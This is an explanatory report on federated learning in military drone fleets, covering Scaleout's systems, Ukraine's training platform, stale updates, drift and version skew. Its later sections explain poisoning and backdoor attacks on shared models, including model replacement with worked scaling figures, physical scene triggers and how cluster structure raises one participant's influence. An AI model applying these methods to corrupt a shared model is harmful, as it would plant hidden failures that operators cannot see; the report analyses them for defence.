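Researchers from Uppsala University founded the Swedish company Scaleout in 2018 to sell federated learning software. NATO's innovation accelerator, DIANA, selected it in February 2025 for a project called Federated Aerial Intelligence for Recon (FEDAIR), according to Uppsala University's *Uppsala innovation in cyber security to help NATO* (2025).

TecnoAndroid's *Scaleout Systems* outlines a design in which small models run on drones, pilots' tablets and command-post computers. These devices occasionally send selected updates to a computer at platoon or company headquarters, which retrains the models with information from several sources and returns new versions when it can. The headquarters computer sits where an edge node would in hierarchical federated learning, but it does the training as well as combining the updates.

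In a September 2026 TechRadar interview, *Resilience comes from designing for disconnection, not assuming more connectivity*, Scaleout's chief executive, Andreas Hellander, said that in flight, small platforms typically only run models, while retraining and approval happen on a ground node or a more capable edge computer. Software at the ground node picks out the frames most likely to improve the model, such as those with unfamiliar objects or uncertain detections. A person labels these frames, and the node then adjusts the model and tests it against a benchmark. The node may also run the model in shadow mode before an operator approves it. Sites with a connection can exchange model updates and combine them.

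He also said that onboard learning exists in research, but that "uncontrolled mid-mission retraining creates serious assurance problems". A drone that retrained itself this way would end its flight using a model that nobody had checked.

His company, Scaleout, gives a different account in its brochure *Sovereign Edge AI Software* (2026), which says that a drone that loses its signal during a mission "continues learning" and that its updates merge automatically once it reconnects. The interview is probably the better guide to what the company's customers do, because it is more recent and more specific, and because Hellander was admitting a limit that doesn't help him sell software. The brochure may describe a feature that nobody has yet used on a mission.

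Scaleout has shown its software in two military settings. Tom's Hardware's *Autonomous NATO strike drone uses Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano to independently pick and bomb targets* describes both, based on the company's posts. For the Swedish Air Force, the company linked two ground nodes through a cloud server. One was at an air base with a stable connection. The other was in a laboratory in Uppsala, where testers weakened its connection and then cut it. The isolated node kept detecting objects and selecting useful frames at full speed, and stored the results. When the link returned, it sent its backlog in order of priority: a signal that it was still working, urgent alerts, warnings that the data had changed, model updates and routine measurements.

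This is useful evidence that a ground site can keep working while disconnected without losing its data. It doesn't show whether federated training improved the detector. The test also used only two nodes, and pulling a laboratory machine's network cable is less demanding than jamming a command post.

The other setting was a strike demonstration in January 2026 with the arms manufacturer BAE Systems Bofors. A drone searched for targets, ranked them and attacked an armoured engineering vehicle in under 320 seconds, without any communication. In a flight at −18°C, which Tom's Hardware treats as separate, a small detector ran on an Nvidia Jetson board at about 30 frames a second. These flights tested inference and did not require the model to learn. They show that a cheap onboard computer can run a detector in the cold, but they are sometimes reported together with the company's federated learning,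 so readers can easily assume that the drone was also training.

Scaleout describes its software as deployed under an active licence, so it seems to have a paying customer. Tom's Hardware reported that there had been no NATO procurement order or combat use. Oracle, which supplied the hardware platform for the FEDAIR system, calls the system "field proven", but there are no independent results. No before-and-after accuracy figures from the federated trials appear to be public, so the best measurements for military drone images are still those Sherpa.ai made on rented servers.

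Scaleout has since announced a partnership with AI Verse, a French company that generates artificial training images. Defence Blog's *Sweden and France make AI that learns itself in combat* reports that the companies plan to train counter-drone and surveillance models on these images and then improve them at field sites through federated learning. Artificial images could reduce the labelling work, since the program that generates an image can also record where the drone is in it.

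### Ukraine's training platform

Ukraine's defence ministry has taken almost the opposite approach by gathering its footage in one place. In March 2026 it announced a platform where other organisations can train models on that footage. ArmyInform's *Ukraine Becomes the First in the World to Open Access for Training AI Models* (2026) reports that the platform contains millions of labelled frames from tens of thousands of combat flights. DW reports that the archive holds more than two million hours of video and grows by over five terabytes a day.

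DW also says that allies get "direct access" to the footage, but the ministry describes more restricted access. Its inspector general, Yurii Myronenko, explained in UNITED24 Media's *How Ukraine’s Exclusive War Data Trains AI to Give Allies a Military Edge* that developers submit the code that trains and checks their model, and the platform runs it. Developers can't copy the data or take it away.

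This is central training with controlled access. It resembles federated learning in that the training code goes to the data. But it isn't strictly federated, because the footage has already left the units that recorded it, each model trains in one place, and no server averages contributions from separate sites. A federated version might leave the footage with each brigade, or train one model on Ukrainian and British data while each country kept its own.

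Ukraine's experience also weakens the bandwidth argument for federated learning. The country evidently manages to collect five terabytes a day, which averages about 460 megabits per second. Much of it may be video that pilots were already receiving to fly their drones. An AI developer for Ukraine's National Guard, who goes by "Jack", argued in Euromaidan Press' *9,000 drones, terabytes a day* that a centralised, secure database makes development considerably more efficient. Bandwidth is a better reason for federated learning when drones fly without a video link, or when a site has a slow connection to the rest of the country.

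The ministry already uses models trained on this data to detect targets in Delta, the Ukrainian battle management system. Delta's Vezha tool monitors roughly 50,000 drone video streams. Since Vezha works on video feeds, engineers can probably update it on servers without touching the drones. A drone that has to recognise targets without a link needs its own copy of the model, and less information is public about how those copies get from the platform to the aircraft.

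Access to Avengers Labs, a Ukrainian platform for training drone AI, has widened since March. *Ukraine Grants Defense Firms Access to AI Platform for Autonomous Military Drones* (OECD, 2026), an entry in the OECD's monitor of AI incidents, records that Ukrainian defence companies could use the platform by August. *UK considering using Ukraine's Avengers Labs data for target identification* (Rozouvan, 2026) reports that Britain signed an agreement for access on 24 August and, according to a defence source, was considering using the data for target identification. A month later, *Ukraine's deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies* (Livingstone, 2026) reported that the platform was open to British firms. British firms can therefore train models on the data, but Britain's use of those models is still a proposal.

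### What phone keyboards have that drones lack

Federated learning does run at a very large scale in civilian life. Google uses it to improve next-word suggestions on its phone keyboard. *Towards Federated Learning at Scale* (Bonawitz, Eichner and colleagues, 2019), a Google paper, describes the system. One keyboard model with 1.4 million weights trained on data from 1.5 million people over about five days, in 3,000 rounds of two or three minutes each.

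Federated learning works with phones because there are so many that no single one matters much. The server can wait until enough of them are idle and charging. Between 6 and 10 per cent of the chosen phones still dropped out of a round, so the server usually picked 30 per cent more than it needed and went ahead without the missing ones. A fleet of twenty drones has no such surplus. If the only drone that has flown over snow is out of contact, no other drone can supply an update trained on snow.

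Time is another difference. Over the shared 1-megabit link in the earlier example, a round with twenty drones took 32 minutes, so 3,000 rounds would keep the link busy for 67 days. A fleet would normally need fewer rounds, because it would start from a trained detector and only adjust it. Ten rounds, the number in the Sherpa.ai experiment, would take a little over five hours. That is feasible overnight, but not while the link also has to carry video and commands.

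The labels a keyboard gets from normal typing help with testing as well as training. Google can send a candidate model to phones and have them count how often it predicts the word the person types next. A drone can't score its detections this way. If it misses a vehicle under a camouflage net, a person has to look at the footage to find the mistake.

Ground sites are closer to phones in these respects. They can have a generator, a wired or directional link and someone to label images, which is probably why Scaleout puts training there. But there are still few of them. If two sites have equal amounts of data, each supplies half of the average, so a faulty contribution from one has far more effect than a faulty contribution from one phone among hundreds.

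## What happens when contributions come late or drones run old models?

A drone that returns after a week out of contact causes two problems. Its contribution is based on last week's central model, so merging it may make the current model worse. The drone has also spent the week flying with last week's detector, and may have missed vehicles that a newer release would have found. Engineers call both problems "stale". The server can give a stale contribution less weight or discard it, but neither helps a drone that is still flying with an outdated model.

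### How an old contribution does harm

Suppose a weight in the central model was 0.50 when the drone left. While it was away, updates from the rest of the fleet raised the central value to 0.80, and the drone's own training raised its copy from 0.50 to 0.55. If the server now averages the two models, giving the drone's a share of 0.6, the new value is 0.4 × 0.80 + 0.6 × 0.55 = 0.65. The merge lowers the central value by 0.15, even though the drone's data favoured an increase of 0.05, because the drone's model was still mostly the central model it left with.

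The server can avoid this by adding the drone's change, +0.05, to the current weight. That works only if raising the weight still reduces the error. The drone measured the slope of its error near 0.50, and at 0.80 reducing the error on the same data might require lowering the weight.

### Waiting for everyone, or going ahead

If the server in ordinary federated averaging waits for every reply, no contributions are stale, but one drone out of contact behind a hill can delay the whole fleet. In *SafeLearning*, Ahmed Chaouch, Oudenani and colleagues simulated 20 drones around a base station with a range of 250 metres. They picked two drones at random for each of 100 rounds. Of the 200 selections, 8 ended in a dropout when the drones flew at 2 to 15 metres per second, and 13 when they flew at 30 to 40. If a server needed all 20 replies and each drone dropped out independently at those rates,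 44 per cent of rounds would be complete at the lower speeds and 26 per cent at the higher speeds.

The alternative to waiting for late drones is to go ahead without them. Google's keyboard system picks more phones than it needs and keeps only the fastest replies. Nguyen, Rabbat and colleagues (2021), in *Federated Learning with Buffered Asynchronous Aggregation*, object that this wastes the other devices' work and biases the selection. Under Mahmood and colleagues' stricter rule, a lead drone merges its group's contributions only when it has all of them, from the same round and the same central model, and the cloud accepts only those based on its latest version. This avoids mixing incompatible models, but one late member can hold up its whole group, and rejected contributions waste the radio time used to send them.

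A server can also avoid choosing drones that are likely to drop out. Ahmed Chaouch's team gave higher scores to drones that were close to the base station, slow and steady, and chose the two with the highest scores. At the lower speeds, this cut dropouts from 8 to 4. Final accuracy was only slightly higher, at 95.63 per cent compared with about 95 for random selection. The rule could also do harm in a real fleet, because a drone hovering beside the base station scores highest but has probably collected the least new data. The team warns that choosing drones by battery or computing power can create a similar bias by leaving out drones with valuable data.

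### Merging contributions as they arrive

Asynchronous federated learning does away with the fixed round. The best-known early version is FedAsync, from Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2019), in *Asynchronous Federated Optimization*. Whenever a model arrives, the server computes

new model = (1 − *a*) × old model + *a* × arriving model

The share *a* shrinks as the arriving model's age increases. Age is the number of new central versions created since the device downloaded its copy. One of their formulas divides the base share by the square root of (age + 1). A base share of 0.6 stays at 0.6 for a fresh contribution and falls to 0.6 / √9 = 0.2 for one that is eight versions old. In the example above, a share of 0.2 would have moved the weight from 0.80 to 0.75 instead of 0.65.

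Another of their formulas works almost like a deadline, leaving the share unchanged up to a chosen age and then cutting it sharply. With the settings they used for images, a contribution four versions old keeps its full share of 0.6, but one five versions old gets about 0.055.

Xie and colleagues tested these rules on small photographs and text, with the data split among 100 simulated devices. Older contributions slowed the training without ruining it, and discounting them made it more stable. However, the researchers chose each contribution's age at random, whereas in a drone fleet a contribution's lateness is often related to the data the drone has collected.

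The right amount of discounting seems to depend on the system. *Asynchronous Hierarchical Federated Learning* (2022) applied a discount at both the edge and the centre, with 20 simulated devices. Dividing a contribution's weight by (age + 1) made training unstable, and accuracy never exceeded 55 per cent. Dividing by the square or cube of (age + 1) gave more than 60 per cent. At an age of eight, the square leaves a contribution with 1/81 of its normal weight, which is close to dropping it.

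Nguyen's team at Meta proposed buffered merging, or FedBuff, as a compromise between full rounds and merging one contribution at a time:

1. Devices download the current model, train and reply whenever they are ready.
2. The server adds each arriving change to a buffer.
3. When the buffer holds *K* changes, the server applies their average to the central model and empties the buffer.

They found that *K* = 10 worked well across their tests. In the abstract, they claim 3.3 times the efficiency of synchronous training and up to 2.5 times that of FedAsync. Much of the gain over synchronous training comes from scale, though. Going from 100 phones per round to 1,000 in synchronous training cut the number of rounds by less than half, and a fleet of twenty drones is too small to run into those diminishing returns.

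Buffering also helps with privacy, because the server can work with the sum of ten contributions without seeing any individual one. Secure aggregation, the usual cryptographic method for this, has each device add random numbers to its contribution that cancel out in the total. *Secure Aggregation for Buffered Asynchronous Federated Learning* (So and Güler, 2021) points out that these numbers may not cancel when the buffer mixes contributions from different rounds, and presents a protocol that handles this.

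No merging rule gets rid of staleness without a drawback. Letting one drone train at a time is the surest way to keep every contribution fresh, but it would take far too long. Alahyane and Comte (2025), in *Optimizing Asynchronous Federated Learning*, analysed this trade-off with queueing theory and found that minimising staleness alone slows the system drastically.

Age is also a crude measure for drones. *Asynchronous Decentralized Federated Learning over Lossy Wireless Links* (2026) notes that these methods usually count age in versions rather than hours. A week-old contribution therefore has an age of zero if no other drone has reported since, even if it has snowed and the ground now looks different. The paper adds that earlier methods assume a model arrives whole, whereas a poor radio link may deliver only part of it.

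### Why the hardest places count least

Drones lose contact most often in mountains, in cities and near jammers, which may also be where the fleet has the least data. Discounting contributions by age gives the least weight to those from drones in these places. An attacker can also use jamming to block contributions from chosen drones.

Suppose the best value for one of the model's weights is 0.2 on a valley drone's data and 0.8 on a mountain drone's, and each drone trains until it reaches its best value. The valley drone reports eight times while the mountain drone is away, so the central weight settles at 0.2. The mountain drone's contribution is now eight versions old, and the server gives it a share of 0.2, which raises the central weight to 0.32. After the valley drone's next three reports, the central weight is back to about 0.21.

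Turning off the discount would only partly help. The mountain drone would then raise the weight to 0.56, but the next three valley reports would lower it to 0.22. The larger problem is that the valley drone reports eight times as often as the mountain drone.

Chang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Participation Imbalance Bias in Asynchronous Federated Learning*, studied this effect and proposed a different rule, ACE. The server stores the latest update from every device and applies the average of all of them whenever a new one arrives. Each device has only one entry, so reporting more often doesn't give it a larger share of the average. For twenty drones with 6-megabyte updates, the store would take only 120 megabytes.

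They compared the rules in simulation on a task of sorting newsgroup posts into 20 topics. The table gives accuracy with a small language model.

| Merging rule | Very uneven data | Nearly even data |
|---|---|---|
| One at a time, no discount | 49.3% | 62.2% |
| One at a time, late updates discounted | 52.4% | 65.3% |
| Buffered (FedBuff) | 55.7% | 68.1% |
| Latest from every device, very old ones left out | 63.1% | 72.6% |
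| Latest from every device (ACE) | 63.7% | 73.1% |

Discounting gained about three points, which is within the margins of error for the uneven data. ACE gained 14.4 points on the uneven data and 10.9 when the data was nearly even, so correcting the bias can explain only part of its advantage. Averaging over every device also makes each step less erratic. The devices took only one training step before each report, to keep the comparison clean, whereas a drone would take many.

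With ACE, if a drone disappears for a month, the server keeps applying its last update, even though the model has since changed. The variant in the fourth row avoids this by leaving out any update older than a set limit. Chang and colleagues tested it on images, with up to 70 per cent of devices dropping out halfway through 500 server updates. Limits between 10 and 50 versions worked well. A limit of 1 excluded too many devices, and a limit of 100 or more let in too many old updates. The mean delay in their tests was 5 versions, so a fleet with longer gaps would have to find its own range.

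Neither version can recover what a missing drone would have learned since its last report. *Air-FedGA* (2025), a method for wireless networks, also notes that uneven data can worsen the harm from staleness. An operator can at least check how well the central model does on footage from each area, and give extra weight to a rare contribution if a person has confirmed that it shows something new. Giving extra weight automatically would be dangerous, since an attacker could also send a rare contribution.

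### What satellites do about gaps in contact

Satellites face the same problem, but their delays are easier to predict. *Satellite Intelligence* (2026), a survey, explains that most operators can afford only a few ground stations, so each low-orbit satellite has only short windows to exchange data. Operators can calculate those windows from the orbit and plan the training around them. *On-Orbit Space AI* (2026), another survey, suggests more local training when the next contact is far off and less when it is close.

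Other proposals keep devices useful between contacts. In *CoCoFL* (2026), ground devices waiting for a satellite keep training up to a staleness limit, then store the result until the next pass. *Hierarchical Asynchronous Federated Learning over Space-Air-Ground Integrated Networks* (Wang and Tan, 2026) has the satellites combine models, help with training and pass models to each other.

Drone operators can use some of this. They don't know when a jammer will stop, but they usually know when a drone will land, so they can treat the landing as its contact window. However, training for longer during the gap has a drawback, as in the earlier coast and forest example.

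There is little direct evidence on which merging rule suits drones. In the forest-to-city test by Mahmood and colleagues, an asynchronous method that discounted late contributions ended at 87 per cent accuracy, five points above ordinary federated averaging. Their own method, which rejects late contributions, scored higher still, but it differs in so many other ways that the result is almost no evidence of whether rejection helps.

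### Drift

The scenes below a drone may change while it keeps running an old release. The growing mismatch between the model's input and its training data is called drift. Familiar objects may look different, as cars do under snow. The mix of objects may change, for instance when a road that used to carry farm traffic fills with lorries. Or objects may appear that the model has no class for.

In the Cyprus tests by Riz and colleagues, a detector trained at the other site scored up to 61 per cent lower than one trained at the test site. These results are better evidence of how performance drops when a drone moves somewhere new than of how fast a model ages in one place.

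A drone can check for drift without labels by tracking how uncertain its predictions are. In the system of Mahmood and colleagues, each drone measures how widely its predictions spread over the possible classes, averaged over five rounds. If this average exceeds the 95th percentile of the values seen on familiar data, the drone adjusts a few local scaling parameters to make its predictions less uncertain and leaves the rest of the model unchanged.

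This can catch a model that has become unsure, but not one that is confidently wrong. If a new paint scheme makes a tank look like a bus, the drone may report a bus with high confidence and raise no alarm. The adjustment has a related flaw, because it rewards confident predictions even when they are wrong.

### Two drones, two releases

Version skew occurs when drones in the same fleet run different releases of the model, perhaps because some were out of contact when the latest one went out. Each release may work well on its own but still cause problems when the drones work together.

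Suppose drone A runs release 7, which has a single class called "truck". Drone B runs release 8, which splits it into "fuel truck" and "cargo truck". Both report an object only if one class has a probability of at least 0.5. Drone A gives a vehicle 0.62 for "truck", passes the track to B and flies home. Drone B gives the same vehicle 0.35 for "fuel truck" and 0.30 for "cargo truck". These add up to 0.65, so B's model is slightly more confident than A's that the vehicle is a truck. But neither class reaches 0.5, so B reports nothing and the fleet loses the track.

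Different thresholds can have the same effect. If release 8 kept the old classes but raised the threshold to 0.7 to reduce false alarms, a vehicle that scored 0.62 on both drones would vanish from the operator's map when B took over. If A later relieved B, the vehicle would reappear, along with others that B had ignored. An analyst might mistake this for movement on the ground.

Some of these failures are easy to prevent. Drones can attach the release number to every track, and B can add its two truck scores when it takes over from a drone running an older model. A can also keep following the vehicle until B confirms finding it. A fleet-wide threshold helps less than it seems to, because retraining can change how often a score of 0.62 is right.

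Version skew also affects training. A new class adds weights to the model's final layer, so a contribution from a drone on release 7 no longer fits the central model. Mahmood and colleagues send out the parts of their model as one set with a single version number, which stops a drone from combining old and new parts. Drones in their system also adjust the model locally, so two drones on the same release may still produce slightly different outputs.

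### Leaving the old model in place

A newer model isn't always better for a particular drone. In the Cyprus results, the runway-trained detector has an average precision of 46.2 on the runway and 21.3 on the dirt road, while the detector trained on both sites scores 42.1 and 36.3. Switching a drone from the first to the second would lower its score by 4.1 points on the runway and raise it by 15 on the dirt road. By a rough calculation, the switch raises the drone's average score only if it spends more than about 21 per cent of its time over the dirt road. If average precision is a fair measure of what matters, a drone that never leaves the runway should keep its old model.

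Operators also learn which mistakes a model tends to make, such as confusing haystacks with vehicles, and a new release may make different ones. The new release takes radio time to deliver, needs testing, and may need legal approval. If only half the fleet can receive it before a mission, keeping every drone on the old release may be safer than flying a mix of the two.

The case for waiting is much weaker when an adversary is adapting. The adversary can study an old detector's blind spots and paint its vehicles to exploit them, and may also try to trick drones into keeping or reinstalling an old release. Even without an adversary, a model's test results go out of date along with its training data. For example, a detector that passed its tests on farmland in July has not been tested on the same fields under snow.

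## How can one compromised participant poison the shared model?

Federated averaging normally dilutes one drone's mistakes. In the earlier three-drone example, drone C's change of +0.40 raised the central weight by only 0.04, because C had a tenth of the images. But the server can't check how a drone produced its change, and the averaging formula doesn't limit the change's size. An enemy who controls one drone can therefore train harmful behavior into the central model, which then reaches the whole fleet in the next release.

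### Corrupted data and corrupted contributions

*Not All Edges are Equally Robust* (2025), a study of attacks on federated learning, classifies poisoning by what the attacker changes. In data poisoning, the attacker tampers with the training data, for example by labelling trucks as buses, and the drone's software trains on it as usual. In model poisoning, the attacker directly alters the model update that the drone sends.

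Altering the contribution gives an attacker more control than poisoning the data, because training limits what bad data can do. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a function that returns the larger of two numbers. Its slope with respect to either number is always 0 or 1, so no training data can produce a slope of 50, whereas an attacker who writes the contribution directly can enter any number. But that attacker must take over the drone's software, while data poisoning only requires influence over what the drone trains on.

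Attackers also differ in their aims. Some want to make the model less accurate in general. If the loss is small, the operator may not notice. Shejwalkar and colleagues give the example of a model that could reach 85 per cent accuracy but reaches only 78 to 82 per cent under attack, and whose owner assumes this is the best available. A drone operator could easily make the same mistake, since nobody knows in advance how well a detector should do over new terrain.

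Other attackers want to plant a backdoor, which lets the model work normally until a chosen trigger appears. Ordinary test images don't contain the trigger, so the model can pass its tests. In *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (2018), Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues distinguish two types of trigger. One is a pattern of pixels that the attacker must add to the digital image, which is hard to do to a drone's camera feed in flight. The other is a feature of the scene, such as an unusual colour of car. The second type is more dangerous for drones, because the enemy could paint the trigger on its vehicles without tampering with any other drone.

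### Scenes staged for honest drones

An enemy can also poison the data without controlling any drone, by arranging what the drones film. If the enemy disguises its tanks so well that labelers mark them as sheds, every uncompromised drone that trains on those images learns to classify the disguised tanks as sheds. Correct labels don't fully prevent this kind of attack. If the enemy covers buses with a distinctive netting for a month, the detector may learn to associate the netting with buses and then mistake a tank under the same netting for a bus.

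A staged scene can affect more than one drone's contribution to the average. If eight of twenty drones fly over it, it affects eight contributions, even though those drones are working properly. Central retraining is vulnerable to the same attack.

The closest measurement comes from Shejwalkar and colleagues, who simulated 50 honest organisations training a model on data from their users. A small fraction of the users supplied mislabelled data, each up to 100 times as much as an average user. This had no real effect on accuracy, whether the bad users were spread out or concentrated in a few organisations. But the simulated attackers were trying to lower accuracy on everything, which takes more poisoned data than changing the model's response to one object. Honest users also vastly outnumbered them, whereas an enemy chooses how nearly all of its own vehicles look. The team did not test poisoned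 data with correct labels, leaving that for later work.

### Replacing the model in one round

Bagdasaryan and colleagues showed that a single participant can install a model of its own choosing, a method they called model replacement. It follows from the averaging formula. With ten participants who have equal amounts of data, the server computes

*w*(new) = *w* + (1/10) × (sum of the ten changes)

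When the model has almost finished learning, the honest participants' changes are small and point in different directions, so the nine of them add up to roughly zero. That leaves

*w*(new) ≈ *w* + (1/10) × (attacker's change)

To move a weight in the central model from *w* to *x*, the attacker has to send a change of 10 × (*x* − *w*), because the server divides the change by ten.

Suppose the server averages the changes from ten drones, the central weight is 0.50, and the attacker wants 0.70. If the nine honest changes add up to zero, an attacker's change of +0.20 would raise the weight only to 0.52, but a change of +2.00 would raise it to 0.70. If the honest changes add up to +0.05, the result is 0.705, still close to the target. The attack is less exact when every drone is learning the same new thing. If the first snow leads the nine honest drones to raise the weight by 0.10 each, the result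 is 0.50 + 0.09 + 0.20 = 0.79.

For a real model, the attacker needs a full set of weights that handles ordinary images correctly and also responds to the trigger. Bagdasaryan and colleagues tested this on a model with 2.7 million weights, about as many as a small drone detector. They trained it on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, with 100 simulated participants. Each round, the server picked ten participants at random and applied only a tenth of their average change, so the attacker had to multiply its change by 100 instead of 10.

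"How To Backdoor Federated Learning" tested whether an attacker could make the shared model label green cars, cars with racing stripes, and cars in front of a striped wall as birds. After one attacker took part in a single round, the model mislabeled these cars almost every time, and its accuracy on other images was unaffected. The backdoor faded gradually as honest participants kept training. It faded sooner for green cars than for striped walls, perhaps because green cars looked more like the honest participants' images. The paper scored each trigger on 1,000 rotated and cropped versions of just three photographs, so the near-perfect figure rests on very few distinct images.

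Poisoning data alone had no effect in a single round. Over many rounds, an attacker who controlled 1 per cent of participants and used model replacement did as well as one who controlled 20 per cent and only poisoned their data. In a word-prediction test with about 80,000 participants, eight compromised participants using model replacement were enough to make the model complete the attacker's sentences as intended half the time. The paper gives the number needed for data poisoning as 400 in one place and as 2.5 per cent of participants, or about 2,000, in another.

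In the word-prediction test, a backdoor inserted early in training soon disappeared, but one inserted near the end lasted a long time. A drone fleet that starts from a trained detector may be in that later, more vulnerable stage from its first round.

### How grouping changes one drone's influence

The multiplier is ten because each of the ten participants has a tenth of the weight in the average. *Adversarial Robustness Unhardening via Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (2023) gives the general rule that the attacker multiplies its change by the inverse of its share. In that work, the attacker uses model replacement to undo a model's training against deceptive images, so that they fool it again.

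In a hierarchical fleet, a drone's share of the average depends on its cluster. For example, twenty drones with equal amounts of data might be divided into one cluster of two and three clusters of six. If the cloud counts the four clusters equally, each gets 1/4 of the average, and each drone in the cluster of two gets half of that, or 1/8. Its share would be 1/20 if all the drones reported directly to the cloud. A compromised lead drone can replace its cluster's whole result, so its share is 1/4 and it needs a multiplier of only four.

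| Compromised drone | Reporting directly to the cloud | Clusters count equally | Clusters count by amount of data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member of the cluster of two | 1/20 | 1/8 | 1/20 |
| Member of a cluster of six | 1/20 | 1/24 | 1/20 |
| Lead of the cluster of two | 1/20 | 1/4 | 1/10 |
| Lead of a cluster of six | 1/20 | 1/4 | 3/10 |

Weighting the clusters by their data brings ordinary drones back to 1/20, but it gives the lead of a large cluster more influence. It also relies on the image counts that the drones and their leads report, and a compromised drone or lead can lie about its count.

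These shares apply to one exchange with the cloud. If a cluster averages several times between exchanges, the attacker can shift the group model each time. In the cluster of two, a change of +0.10 moves the group model by 0.05 per local average, or 0.25 over five averages if the other drone's training doesn't counteract it. A compromised lead can do more to its own group, because it also sends the group model back to the members and can substitute any model.

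A compromised drone can also poison the model when there is no server. In the earlier line of three drones, the middle one has 3/7 of the influence on the final value, instead of an equal share of 1/3, if it averages honestly. If it ignores its neighbours and keeps sending 0.9, the two end drones go from 0 to 0.45, then 0.675, and eventually to 0.9, unless their own training pulls them back.

Adding layers to a federated system can make it more resistant to poisoning. *Security Assessment of Hierarchical Federated Deep Learning* (2024) compared a two-level system with three- and four-level ones, using attackers who reversed the direction of their contributions. With ten compromised participants, the two-level model was badly damaged, while the deeper hierarchies made fewer errors. Even ten compromised servers did them little harm. This is some evidence that intermediate averaging can limit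 the damage from crude sabotage. But the paper did not test model replacement, where the attacker knows its share of the average and scales its contribution to match. The result for servers probably also depends on having many of them, and a drone fleet may have only four leads.

### Why very large systems are hard to poison

Researchers disagree about how much of this matters in practice. The best-known sceptics are Shejwalkar and colleagues, two of whom worked at Google, which runs the phone-keyboard system described earlier. They looked only at attacks that lower general accuracy, and objected that earlier studies let the attacker control 20 to 50 per cent of the participants, usually out of 50 to 100 who all took part in every round. To control 25 per cent of a keyboard's billion installations, an attacker would have to hack 250 million phones.

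They proposed more realistic limits for systems of this kind. There are between a thousand and ten billion participants, and the server picks a small fraction of them at random each round. An attacker can poison the data of at most 0.1 per cent, or take over the software of at most 0.01 per cent. Within those limits, they simulated attacks on plain averaging, with these results:

| Data | Simulated participants | Accuracy without attack | 0.1% send poisoned data | 0.01% send corrupted contributions |
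|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten characters | 34,000 | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 1,000 | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Shopping records | 5,000 | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

The paper concludes that such systems are highly robust, and more so with a simple cap on the size of contributions. Its table supports this less well for plain averaging, where corrupted contributions caused losses of 9 or 10 points on two of the three datasets. For the handwritten characters, the results section differs from the table, giving losses of about 5 points from poisoned data and 2 from corrupted contributions.

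The protection comes mostly from random selection. Among 34,000 participants, 0.01 per cent is three or four attackers, and the server picked 50 participants a round, so an attacker took part in only about one round in 200. The team found that under plain averaging, a single attacker taking part in a round stopped the model from learning anything further. They scored each run by the highest accuracy the model reached in any round, so a model ruined late in training could still score well. That scoring makes sense if the operator tests every version and keeps the best one.

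The same paper's reassuring results don't cover backdoors, which are probably the attack an enemy of a drone fleet would want most. According to an appendix, simple mislabelling can insert a backdoor even into systems with advanced defences.

### Later replies

*BadSampler* (2024) presents an attack designed for these limits and tested under them. Other papers still assume a much stronger attacker. *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency* (2024) added 240 fake participants to 1,200 genuine ones. Across five datasets and nine training methods, the attack raised the model's error rate by 15.84 to 90.67 percentage points without knowing the genuine participants' data or the defences in use. This doesn't contradict the result from Shejwalkar and colleagues, who had assumed that a well-run service would keep fake participants out.

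In *Fake or Compromised?*, Mozaffari and Choudhary (2024) blame much of the field's confusion on such differences in assumptions. They describe an intermediate attacker who compromises a few real participants, trains a generator on their data, and uses the generated data to design a stronger attack. This is a plausible threat to a drone fleet, since a few captured drones could hold a lot of footage.

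The newest large comparison supports the sceptics. *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) simulated 100 participants, 1 to 10 per cent of them malicious, and picked ten at random each round. It combined their updates by plain averaging and tested images, text and tables of records. Under these conditions, attacks became less stable and depended more on the dataset. Several that look strong in idealised tests either stopped working or visibly damaged the model's normal accuracy. The paper is a preprint that still contains drafting notes, so its findings may change.

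Chen and colleagues also ruled out scaled-up contributions because, they said, these damage normal accuracy and expose the attacker. However, Bagdasaryan and colleagues scaled contributions by 100 and found no loss of normal accuracy. By excluding scaling, Chen and colleagues leave out the main reason one participant can be enough to poison the shared model. *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* (2026) also considers model replacement less realistic, and adds that a lone attacker's backdoor may fade as training continues.

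A backdoor's instability is also less reassuring for drones than for phones. Chen and colleagues average an attack's success over the last tenth of the rounds, which is reasonable for a model that changes constantly. But a fleet may fly with one release for a month. If the backdoor is strong in the round that becomes the release, the drones carry it until the next release, even if it would have faded a round later.

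### One drone in ten

Several of the sceptics' assumptions fail for a small fleet. One drone is 10 per cent of a fleet of ten, which is 1,000 times the limit of 0.01 per cent, and 2 per cent of a fleet of fifty, which is 200 times the limit. *XFED* (2026) puts the share that an attacker typically needs at about 20 per cent, which is a huge number of phones but only two drones in a fleet of ten. Its attack doesn't need the compromised participants to communicate, so two captured drones could work separately.

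Selecting participants at random gives a small fleet little protection. Chen and colleagues calculate that an attacker would have to compromise 71 of their 100 participants to be 99 per cent sure of having at least four among the ten picked for a round. They also calculate a 1 in 100,000 chance that a given participant is picked five times in a row. But in a fleet of ten where every drone takes part in every round, four compromised drones are always present, and even one can renew a fading backdoor each round. Even if the server picked two of twenty drones each round, as in the simulation by Ahmed Chaouch's team, a given drone would take part about ten times in 100 rounds. If the two drones picked had equal amounts of data, each would contribute half of the averaged update.

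*Defending the Edge* (2025) tested a system of about this size, with all ten participants taking part in every round. It notes that attackers make up a larger share of each round in such a setup and may overwhelm attempts to detect them. With one existing defence, the backdoor still worked more than 60 per cent of the time, though other defences nearly eliminated it.

The argument from cost is also weaker for drones. Shejwalkar and colleagues point out that a criminal who had broken into thousands of phones could make more money from stolen passwords or ransomware than from poisoning a model. An army that wants to hide its tanks isn't doing it for money, and may need to compromise only one drone.

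Another argument applies to small groups of organisations, such as banks or hospitals. These participants have contracts and professionally maintained computers, so an attacker is unlikely to break in and stay unnoticed for long. The argument holds reasonably well for a guarded ground station, but not for a drone that the enemy can shoot down and take apart.

A military that owns all of its drones has a defensive advantage over Google, which has promised not to look at what people type. The attack by Bagdasaryan and colleagues relies on the server being unable to inspect individual contributions when it uses secure aggregation. The military can examine each contribution, look through a suspicious drone's footage after it lands, and leave that drone out of the next round. A coalition whose members won't show each other their footage would lose some of that advantage.

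### Experiments on drone fleets

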